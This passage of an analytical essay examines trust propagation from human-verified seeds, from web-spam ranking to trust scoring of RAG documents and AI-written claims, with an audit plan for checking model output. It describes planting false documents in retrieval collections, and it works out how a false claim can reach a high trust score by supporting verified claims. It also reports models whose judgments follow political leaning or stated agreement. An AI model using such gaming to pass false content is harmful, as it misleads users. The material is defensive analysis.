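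These mostly test whether links contain useful information, since the neural networks learn how to combine evidence from neighbours instead of following a fixed rule. Keßler and colleagues also tried something closer to simple trust propagation, predicting each site's reliability from the average reliability of its neighbours. This was right only 38% of the time, barely better than random guessing at 36% and worse than answering "questionable" every time. Sites tended to connect to others of similar reliability, but the correlation was only 0.22. The average site had 153 neighbours, so averaging probably pushed most predictions toward the middle. Sharing two sites in the same chat is also much weaker evidence of approval than linking from one to the other.

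### Test sets that share an attacker

Gan and Suel point out a problem with choosing test items at random. A few large groups of sites produced most of the spam in their Swiss data, and sites in the same group were often nearly identical. A random split puts some members of each group in the training set and others in the test set. A program can then do well by recognising spammers it has already seen, and still fail against a new one. The same could happen with news sites that share an owner. A stricter test would keep whole groups out of the training set and use them only for testing.

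Bad items can also be too scarce to show precisely how well a method detects them. *A Multi-View Media Profiling Suite* (2026) provides ratings for 2,550 news outlets, but only 203 have a low or very low rating for factual reporting. Its test set of 254 outlets should therefore contain about 20 such outlets. If a method caught ten of the 20, its true detection rate could be from about 30% to 70%.

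### Reliable at the ends, mixed in the middle

In both large trials that checked a ranking band by band, the ranking was most accurate at one end (the top for TrustRank, the bottom for SybilRank) and gave mixed results further along. An operator could therefore act on scores at the accurate end after a modest audit and use most of the remaining human checks on the mixed region.

Links also improved predictions in the studies that combined them with other evidence, including Gan and Suel's, even when the program already used the text.

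None of these studies measured how the share of bad items changes with distance from the seeds, so they can't show where an operator should stop trusting the scores. They also tested attackers who had no chance to respond to the new ranking. An operator would have to repeat the checks once the scores are in use, because spammers and people running fake accounts would then have a reason to seek links from the items that score highest.

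## Experiments on documents that AI systems read

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a user's question and gives them to a language model. The model bases its answer on those passages, so a false document near the top of the search results can lead to a false answer.

The search usually ranks documents by relevance alone, and a false document can be just as relevant as a true one. Trust scores could help, but the documents in such a collection often don't link to or rate one another. Experimenters therefore have a language model read documents in pairs and add a support edge if they agree or a contradiction edge if they conflict. Most pairs are unrelated and get no edge.

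### ClaimTrust

Qian, Li and Wang (2025) built an early system of this kind, ClaimTrust. They took 814 political news articles from a public fake-news dataset, extracted 2,173 factual claims, and found 965 relations in which one claim supported or contradicted another. These relations became edges between the articles. ClaimTrust then runs a modified PageRank, which repeatedly updates each article's score from the scores of connected articles until the scores settle. Support raises an article's score, and contradiction lowers it.

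This rule lacks TrustRank's main protection. TrustRank would give a score of zero to two unverified articles that support only each other, but under this rule they settle at 0.87, which is also the highest score in the output that Qian and colleagues print.

ClaimTrust tested whether its scores improved a RAG system's answers to 200 questions. The system gave the exact answer to three questions (an accuracy of 0.015) both with and without the scores. A language model that graded the answers more leniently gave them an average of 0.365 without the scores and 0.406 with them.

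This is weak evidence that the method works. If the grader's score is roughly the share of acceptable answers, the improvement is about eight questions, which could easily be chance. No person checked whether the grader was right. Qian and colleagues also don't state how many articles they trusted at the start, so we can't tell from their results how much a few human checks achieve.

### TrustPropRAG's loss function

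TrustPropRAG, a system from September 2026, comes with much more evidence. It starts with labels on some of the documents, both good and bad, so it has known-bad seeds as well as ordinary ones. Every document gets a trust score τ between 0 and 1. The target is 0.9 for a document labelled good and 0.1 for one labelled bad. TrustPropRAG looks for the scores that make this total, called the loss, as small as possible:

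$$\sum_{\text{support}} w_{ij}(\tau_i-\tau_j)^2 \;+ \sum_{\text{contradiction}} w_{ij}(\tau_i+\tau_j-1)^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{i\in F}(\tau_i-y_i)^2$$

Here w_ij is the weight of the edge between documents i and j, F is the set of labelled documents, and y_i is the target for document i. The first sum pulls the scores of supporting documents together. The second pushes contradicting documents towards opposite scores, so a document that contradicts one scored 0.9 moves towards 0.1. The third keeps labelled documents near their targets, with a strength λ that the designers set to 1.

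Suppose document A supports B, B contradicts C, and all the weights are 1. If A is the only labelled document and its label is good, scores of 0.9 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.1 for C bring the loss to zero. If C also gets a good label, no set of scores can do so, and the loss is lowest at 0.7 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.7 for C. A and C both score below the 0.9 that a good label would otherwise give them, because the edges are evidence that one of the labels is wrong.

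The contradiction term has the same problem that Guha and colleagues found with distrust between people, where two negatives make a positive. Suppose three documents date a battle to 1809, 1812 and 1815, and the first is wrong. The second and third both contradict the first, so a bad label on the first raises both their scores, but at most one of them can be right. An edge between the second and third would show this conflict, if the language model detected it.

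### How far a label's influence reaches

TrustPropRAG's designers prove a lemma that limits how much a label can affect distant documents. If the targets of some labelled documents k change by Δy_k, the score of document i changes by at most

$$|\Delta\tau_i| \le 2\gamma\lambda \sum_{k} |\Delta y_k|\, q^{\,d(i,k)}, \qquad q=\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}-1}{\sqrt{\kappa}+1}$$

where d(i,k) is the number of edges on the shortest path between i and k, and γ is a constant for the given graph. The lemma requires every connected part of the graph to contain at least one label. A similar argument shows that the effect of a wrong edge also fades with distance.

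This resembles the αᵏ limit on distant trust in TrustRank, but TrustRank's designers chose α, whereas q depends on the graph and the labels. q is calculated from κ, the ratio of how sharply the loss rises in its steepest direction to how sharply it rises in its flattest. The flattest direction is usually a set of documents whose scores could all shift together without raising the loss much, because few labels constrain them. If κ is 9, then q is 0.5 and the limit halves with each edge. If κ is 100, q is 0.82.

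With few labels, the lemma's bound may be almost uninformative. In a chain of ten documents, each supporting the next, with a good label on the first, all ten score 0.9, so the label's influence doesn't fade. Here κ is about 175 and q is 0.86. Once γ is included, the lemma allows the last document's score to change by up to 6.6 times as much as the label, when it actually changes by the same amount. If all ten documents had labels, q would be 0.38.

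In TrustPropRAG, a label's influence fades only because other labels compete with it. A long path doesn't weaken it by itself, even though the language model may have made a mistake at each extra edge.

### What spreading the labels added

The designers tested TrustPropRAG on questions from MS MARCO (805 documents), Natural Questions (893) and TriviaQA (1,037). They planted false documents that contradicted the factual ones. They then simulated human checks by revealing the correct label for a random 30% of documents, about 240 to 310 per collection.

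TrustPropRAG combines each document's relevance with its trust score, giving trust a weight of 0.6, and passes the top five documents to a language model, each labelled as high, medium or low trust. Across the three question sets and three search methods, the method raised the share of factual documents in the top five from 38–57% to 77–96%. Exact-answer accuracy was 0.03 to 0.11 higher than with the best of several rival methods.

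The rivals had no labels, though, so some of that advantage may have come from the labels themselves. A separate test on MS MARCO and Natural Questions addresses this by adding the parts of the system one at a time:

| Version | Factual documents in the top five | Exact-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 51% | 0.31 |
| Labels, but no spreading | 62% | 0.36 |
| Labels spread along inferred edges | 79% | 0.44 |
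| Full system, with edges between documents from the same source | 92% | 0.49 |

The second version promotes documents labelled good and removes those labelled bad. Removing 30% of the false documents would alone raise the factual share from 51% to about 60%, so 62% is roughly what we would expect. The increase from 62% to 79% is the best evidence that spreading works, because both versions use the same labels.

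The trust scores helped mainly by changing which documents the model read. In another test on MS MARCO, showing the model trust scores for the same five documents raised accuracy from 0.28 to 0.35. Using the scores to select documents, but not showing the scores to the model, raised it to 0.41, and doing both raised it to 0.46. More capable models benefited about as much as weaker ones, with an average gain of 0.23 for GPT-5 and 0.21 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. This suggests that GPT-5 could not reliably spot the false documents unaided.

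Most of the benefit came from the first labels. On MS MARCO, accuracy rose sharply when 10% of documents had labels and more slowly after that. Even when 40% of the labels were deliberately wrong, TrustPropRAG did better than with no labels, whatever share of documents had labels.

Spreading can correct wrong labels by pooling them. If 25 labelled documents all belong together and each label has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 85% of the time. This assumes the errors are random, as they were in the test. If the same kind of convincing falsehood fooled the checker every time, pooling would not help.

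### Edges that are often wrong

A small language model with about 44 million parameters inferred the edges, and the designers measured the edges' accuracy. They counted a contradiction edge as correct if it joined a factual document to a false one, and a support edge as correct if it joined two documents of the same kind.

By this standard, 65% of the contradiction edges were correct on MS MARCO, 69% on Natural Questions and 58% on TriviaQA. Support edges were correct 71% of the time on MS MARCO and 68% on Natural Questions. If half the documents in a collection were false, edges drawn at random would be correct about half the time. On MS MARCO and Natural Questions, the model found only 14% to 21% of the relations it should have found, because it judged most pairs to be unrelated.

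Errors of this size add up quickly along a path. Suppose each edge is correct 70% of the time and the errors are independent. A label that travels along one edge then points the right way 70% of the time. After two edges this falls to 58%, and after three to 53%, which is hardly better than a coin toss. (It isn't lower because two wrong edges can cancel out.)

Spreading still worked in the experiment, probably because few labels had to travel far. With 30% of documents labelled at random, a document with five neighbours has an 83% chance of having at least one labelled neighbour. Labels from several neighbours can also outweigh the error from a bad edge. If only 2% of documents were labelled, that chance would be about 10%, and most documents would rely on labels from further away.

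A larger language model would probably infer better edges, but building the graph was already the slowest step. It took 10 to 18 minutes for each collection, while computing the scores took less than half a second. If the system compares every pair of documents, ten times as many documents would take about a hundred times as long.

### An easy test in three respects

The full system's 92% depends on the assumption that each source is either entirely factual or entirely false. MS MARCO and Natural Questions didn't come with usable source groups, so the designers simulated them and never put a factual document and a false one in the same group. Every edge between documents from the same source was therefore correct, and one correct label was good evidence about the whole group. Real sources, such as newspapers and online forums, can contain both accurate and mistaken documents. The 79% from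 inferred edges alone is a better guide to how the method might perform without the simulated groups.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, Hwang, Park and colleagues describe a system that estimates how reliable each source is to improve RAG. This makes sense when sources differ a lot in reliability, but it can't identify the occasional false document from a good source.

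The false documents were synthetic too. A document written to contradict another may conflict with it more clearly than two real articles that differ in their dates, definitions or emphasis. The designers therefore ran a smaller test on 100 questions with conflicting pages from real web searches. TrustPropRAG answered 59 correctly, compared with 56 for the best rival and 48 for ordinary RAG. The lead over ordinary RAG is encouraging, but the three-question lead over the best rival could easily be luck. TrustPropRAG also had help again from labels on 30% of the documents.

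A seed set of 30% is large compared with TrustRank's 178 seeds, which were about 0.0006% of the AltaVista sites. One full-time checker, spending five minutes on each document, would need about four years to label even 10% of a collection of a million. The measure of success also counts labelled documents that appear in the top five, so the method isn't tested only on unlabelled documents.

### Labels spread over model answers

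Other experiments spread labels over the answers that language models write. Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, had ten small models answer 200 factual questions, such as who won Wimbledon in 2022, 150 times each. They converted each answer into a point in a 384-dimensional space, where answers with similar meanings were close together. True answers tended to be closer together than false ones. For each question and model, they used some labelled answers to find the direction that best separated true from false, then used it to label the rest.

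The method was right 87.2% of the time, but 80.9% of the answers were false, so always guessing "false" would have been right about 81% of the time. The method's advantage varied greatly between models. For Phi-4, it was right 85.2% of the time, compared with about 66% for always guessing "false". On Mistral 7B's answers, always guessing "false" would have been slightly better than the method, at about 88% against 86.8%.

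Ricco and colleagues emphasise that 30 to 50 labels are enough, because accuracy improves little with more. However, the 87.2% comes from a test that used two thirds of the answers as labelled examples, or up to 100 per question. The labels came from the language model Claude, which agreed with human checkers 87.9% of the time. Each new question or model also needs its own labels. Spreading labels saves little work on questions as simple as who won Wimbledon, because a person who can check 30 answers already knows the correct one.

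*TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on mathematics problems with and without known answers, using the first kind to help it learn from the second. When a problem has no known answer, the model tries it several times, and its most common answer becomes a provisional label. This is risky because a model that keeps making the same mistake learns to make it more confidently.

TraPO chooses which provisional labels to trust by tracking the model's progress during training. For each problem, it records how often the model's attempts match the known or provisional answer at each stage. It then keeps the unlabelled problems whose records most resemble those of the labelled ones, and adds them to the group it compares others with. The labelled problems act as seeds, and similarity between records takes the place of links.

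| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 45,000 unlabelled problems, best existing method | 38.3% |
| 1,000 labelled problems | 39.4% |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, simply mixed | 40.0% |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, using TraPO | 42.6% |

Simply adding the unlabelled problems raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, while TraPO's selection raised it by 3.2. With 4,000 labelled problems and 12,000 unlabelled ones, TraPO did better than training on 45,000 labelled problems. These accuracies are on new test problems with known answers, which makes them a fairer measure of success than agreement with another model. But Yang and colleagues measure how well the trained model solves problems, and a few wrong provisional labels may do little harm in training, whereas a reader who relies on a wrong label is misinformed.

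### What a few labels can and can't fix

*EigenBench* (2025) applies EigenTrust, without any human labels, to a group of language models that judge one another's behaviour. Every model starts with the same score, and the final scores describe the group's collective opinion. If most of the models share a bias, the scores will reflect it, with no seed to correct them.

A few labels can help a great deal if the judges are wrong more often than right. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) simulates a language model judging the same items repeatedly. In one simulation, the model accepted bad items more often than good ones. Without labels, a random good item had only a 27% chance of ranking above a random bad one. With correct labels on 10% of the items, this rose to 72%. Reversing the original ranking would have given 73%, so the labels helped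 mostly by showing that the ranking was backwards. When the model already favoured good items, labels didn't make the ranking more accurate.

Labels can also spread something other than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ways of getting a language model to judge statements that people can't easily check. One approach trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activity for easy statements with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger, and then applies it to harder statements. Another uses no labels and looks for judgments that are consistent with one another.

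Both approaches tended to pick up whatever feature stood out most to the model. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, nearly all the methods' answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In a test with pairs of solutions to math problems, accuracy usually fell by more than ten percentage points when the prompt included a statement that someone agreed with one solution, chosen at random. Combining the two approaches sometimes helped, but not reliably.

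The labels from easy questions were sometimes useful. On a test of spotting malicious computer commands, the classifier gave a random safe sequence a better score than a random malicious one 87% of the time with a large model and 67% with a smaller one. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, because people would use these methods when they had no correct answers to compare with.

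The kind of label matters for websites too. Kondrup and colleagues trained a program that used both links and text on one type of label at a time, then tested it on sites of every type. It was right 76.4% of the time when trained only on phishing labels, but only 47.1% of the time when trained only on misinformation labels. Most of the labelled sites came from phishing lists, so this mainly shows that a program trained on misinformation doesn't learn to recognise phishing.

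## Whether networks of AI claims meet the method's conditions

Suppose a company has 10,000 claims written by language models and can afford to have people check 200 of them. It could link the claims that support or contradict one another and spread trust from the ones that pass. The TrustPropRAG experiments don't show whether this would work, because most of them used labels on 30% of the documents, and 200 checks would cover only 2% of the claims. But we can still ask whether a network of claims has the features that make the method work on the web.

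### False claims that agree with true ones

On the web, trust flows only from the linking page to the page it links to, so a spammer gains no trust by linking to government sites. TrustPropRAG treats support as mutual, so a false claim can gain trust by agreeing with a verified one.

The problem follows from the loss that Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use to calculate trust scores. Suppose a person has verified claim V. False claim F has only one edge, a support edge to V with a weight of 1. The loss is then

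$$(\tau_F-\tau_V)^2 + (\tau_V-0.9)^2$$

because 0.9 is the target for anything labelled good. Setting both scores to 0.9 brings the loss to zero, so the false claim gets the same score as the verified one.

A claim's distance from a seed doesn't help separate true claims from false ones, as the earlier chain of ten documents showed. If every label is good and every edge is a support edge, every claim connected to a seed scores 0.9, whether it is true or false.

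The method of spreading trust also affects how much an attacker gains by adding more claims. Here V is the only seed, and the false claims have no edges except their support for V:

| Method | Score of one false claim | Scores of 1,000 false claims |
|---|---|---|
| TrustRank, with links from the false claims to V | 0 | 0 each |
| TrustRank, with links in both directions | 0.46 | 0.46 in total |
| TrustPropRAG | 0.9 | 0.9 each |

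Contradiction edges can pull a false claim's score down, but support edges can outvote them. If F supports *s* verified claims and contradicts *c* others, and none of those claims has any other edge, its score is

$$\tau_F = \frac{0.9\,s + 0.1\,c}{s+c}$$

when all the weights and λ are 1. With one edge of each kind, F scores 0.5. With three support edges and one contradiction, it scores 0.7, which is the point at which TrustPropRAG tells the language model that a document has high trust. A document could get there by repeating three verified facts and adding one lie.

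Known-bad seeds also help, though less than one might expect. If someone checks F in the original two-claim example and finds it false, F's score drops from 0.9 to 0.37, but V's also drops, to 0.63, because the support edge still pulls their scores together. TrustPropRAG would describe both as medium trust, even though a person has checked each one. Raising λ to 10, which gives the human checks more weight, moves the scores to 0.17 for F and 0.83 for V.

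All of this is calculated from the formula. Li and Chen did not test false documents designed to agree with verified ones. Their tests also included many bad labels, which would have limited the damage from such documents.

A better solution is to keep track of which claim supports which. "Paris is the capital of France and has 50 million residents" implies "Paris is the capital of France", but verifying the shorter claim provides almost no evidence for the longer one, which is false. Trust should flow from a verified claim only to claims that follow from it, and distrust should flow the other way, since a claim that implies something false must itself be false. A system could record this direction because language models that detect support can judge one direction at a time. An attacker would then need a verified claim that appears to imply the false one, much as an attacker on the web needs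 an attack edge.

### One mistake repeated in many claims

A language model that has learned something false can repeat it in a thousand answers. An algorithm that treats each answer as separate evidence will give the claim too much trust, much as it would if a thousand Sybil identities had endorsed it, even if nobody intended to deceive.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) gave GPT-4.1, a model released in 2025, a set of graduate-level science questions and collected 50 answers to each. When at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, the most common answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but repeating a question cannot reveal a mistake that a model makes every time.

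Asking different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one dataset and 42% in another. Random choices would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

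Later studies found the same pattern in other subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

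Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, provides the most relevant measurement. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. This is the same judgment that creates support and contradiction edges, so shared mistakes here would affect the network's edges as well as its claims. To work out how many independent votes the models were worth, Kohli used the formula

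$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\varphi}$$

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a φ of 0.39, the answer is 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

All nine models gave the same answer for 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, meaning that they disagreed with the majority of 100 people. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagree, but even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

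These correlations may understate the problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), about twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The models didn't necessarily give the same wrong answers, and the answer key could be wrong for a few of the 17.

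For two models, we can calculate directly how often they will both accept a false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance as

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%, independent errors would let 0.5% past both. With a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for the models' answers, 2.1% would get past both.

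In tests on three datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. Half the claims in these datasets were false, so the share would be lower in a collection of mostly true claims. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but changed the rate of shared errors by less than one percentage point.

Gorbett and colleagues also found that checking for contradictions misses some errors. They asked each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. A model that accepts both has contradicted itself, which we can detect without knowing the right answer. But a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent. When two models accepted the same false claim in the three datasets, both contradicted themselves in 30% to 78% of cases. In the rest,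 at least one model was consistently wrong.

*Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of models that compare one another's answers and explain their choices. The network gives more weight to models that have judged well before. It answered 85.9% of a set of hard science questions correctly, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote of the same models. This suggests that models can sometimes recognise a better answer even when most of them would have given a worse one.

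### Counting a model as one source

One remedy is to count all of a model's answers to the same question as one vote. Nine models that agree should count as about two votes, based on Kohli's measurements. A system could also limit the total trust that any one model's claims receive, as flow-based methods do for groups of accounts.

Fortytwo requires each new participant to pass a set of test questions before it can judge others. The tests make it hard to create many useless participants. But an attacker could enter one capable model under a hundred names, and all hundred would pass and then make the same mistakes.

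The analogy with Sybil identities fails in one important way. Fake accounts usually have few links to honest ones, which lets SybilRank separate the two groups. A good model's false claims cover the same subjects as its true ones and have many genuine connections to verified facts, so SybilRank would probably miss them. Limiting the total trust given to the model's claims would still work, but it would limit trust in the true claims as well as the false ones. I know of no experiment that has measured whether the protection justifies the lost trust in true claims.

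### Seeds limited to what people can check

A person can check a date or a quotation in a few minutes, but may need months to check a new mathematical proof and can't yet check a forecast for 2040. Most seeds will therefore be claims that are easy to check. This resembles coverage bias on the web, except that people can't add seeds in a neglected area if they can't verify any claims there.

Hard claims will either have no path from a seed or depend on edges that a language model inferred and nobody checked. TrustPropRAG's edges are typically 70% accurate, and at that rate a label passed along three edges is only slightly more likely to be correct than a coin toss.

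Success on easy claims is also weak evidence of success on hard ones. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests on simple statements, such as number comparisons, fewer than 3% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The figures of 8% to 37% came from harder tasks, such as answering questions about a passage. A company that measured its error rate only on claims that were quick to check could badly underestimate the rate on harder claims.

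Mathematics offers a way around this, because a computer can check each step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes the most extreme example. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the hypothesis as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no human-readable version. The next day, the Lean community confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis. They had to check that the formal statement matched the real one, that the code compiled and proved that statement, and that it didn't exploit a bug in Lean, but they didn't have to follow the argument. When a computer has checked every edge, a claim can be reliable even if it is millions of steps from anything a person has verified.

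The remaining weak point is the edge between the formal statement and the claim in ordinary language. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% came with some Lean code. According to a passage from the same post, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, 290 theorems came with code, and in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. Someone who trusted the headline result because the code had passed would be relying on an edge between the two that doesn't exist.

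Proofs also need a different rule for combining trust. A web page linked from nine good pages and one bad one is probably fine, but a proof that relies on nine true lemmas and one false one fails. TrustRank adds up the trust from each link, so in a large network, if one of ten equally trusted lemmas lost all its trust, the theorem's score would fall by only about 10%. A safer rule would give the theorem no more trust than its least trusted lemma.

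A single sign error in OpenAI's release invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI withdrew all three, none of which had Lean code. The dependencies spread the error but also showed which other papers it affected.

Most claims outside mathematics and software have no equivalent of Lean, so the company has to check a sample of them to find out how far it can rely on its trust scores.

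### Spending 200 checks on 10,000 claims

Suppose the company will accept a group of claims if less than 5% are false. It could use 80 checks to find seeds and 120 to audit the results. The numbers that follow are invented, but the limits come from the audit rule described earlier.

The method first merges each model's repeated answers and records the direction of every support edge. It then picks 80 candidates that lead to many other claims, spread across subjects, with no more than 20 from any one model. If 60 turn out to be true and 20 false, the true claims become seeds and the false ones become known-bad seeds.

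The company next groups the other 9,920 claims into bands by their distance from the nearest good seed. It audits 60 random claims from the closest band and, if that band passes, 60 from the next.

| Links from the nearest good seed | Claims | Audited | False | 95% upper limit on the false share | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 60 | 0 | 4.9% | accept |
| 2 | 2,400 | 60 | 2 | 10% | reject |
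| 3 or more | 3,600 | 0 | – | unknown | leave unverified |
| No path | 3,020 | 0 | – | unknown | leave unverified |

The 200 checks have given the company 960 usable claims, including the seeds. Probably no more than 44 of the 960 are false. That is almost five usable claims per check, but less than a tenth of the collection.

If the company starts with the nearest band and stops at the first failure, its overall risk of accepting a bad band stays within 5%, however many bands there are. To accept any bad band, it would first have to pass the nearest bad one by mistake, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

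However, the plan is so strict that the company would often reject a good band. If 1% of the claims in the nearest band are false, 60 random checks have only a 55% chance of finding no false claims. The company could instead use 75 checks on seeds and 125 on the nearest band, and accept the band if no more than two claims are false. A band with 1% false claims would then pass 87% of the time. With so few checks available, this is probably the better choice, even though it leaves no checks for the second band.

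The audit's limit holds even when claims share errors, because it depends on choosing the claims at random and not on the claims being independent. But the 44 false claims could all come from one mistake about one subject, and someone who used the accepted claims only for that subject would then find most of them wrong. The limit also doesn't apply to claims that the models write later.

If the auditors can't tell whether a claim is true, the company should count it as false. If they find no false claims among the 60 but can't judge six, the upper limit on claims that are false or impossible to check rises to 19%, and the band fails. If the company left those six out, the band would look safe only because the test excluded the hardest claims.

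Checks aimed at suspicious claims can find more errors, but they can't replace random checks. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on two models' internal activity to find false claims that both models had accepted. Among the 10% of accepted claims it found most suspicious, between 31% and 48% were false, compared with 5% to 18% in a random selection. This would be a good way to find known-bad seeds. On unfamiliar datasets, however, the detector's chance of ranking a false claim as more suspicious than a true one fell from 82% to about 65%, and the company would need fresh human checks to know whether the detector also performed worse on the company's claims.
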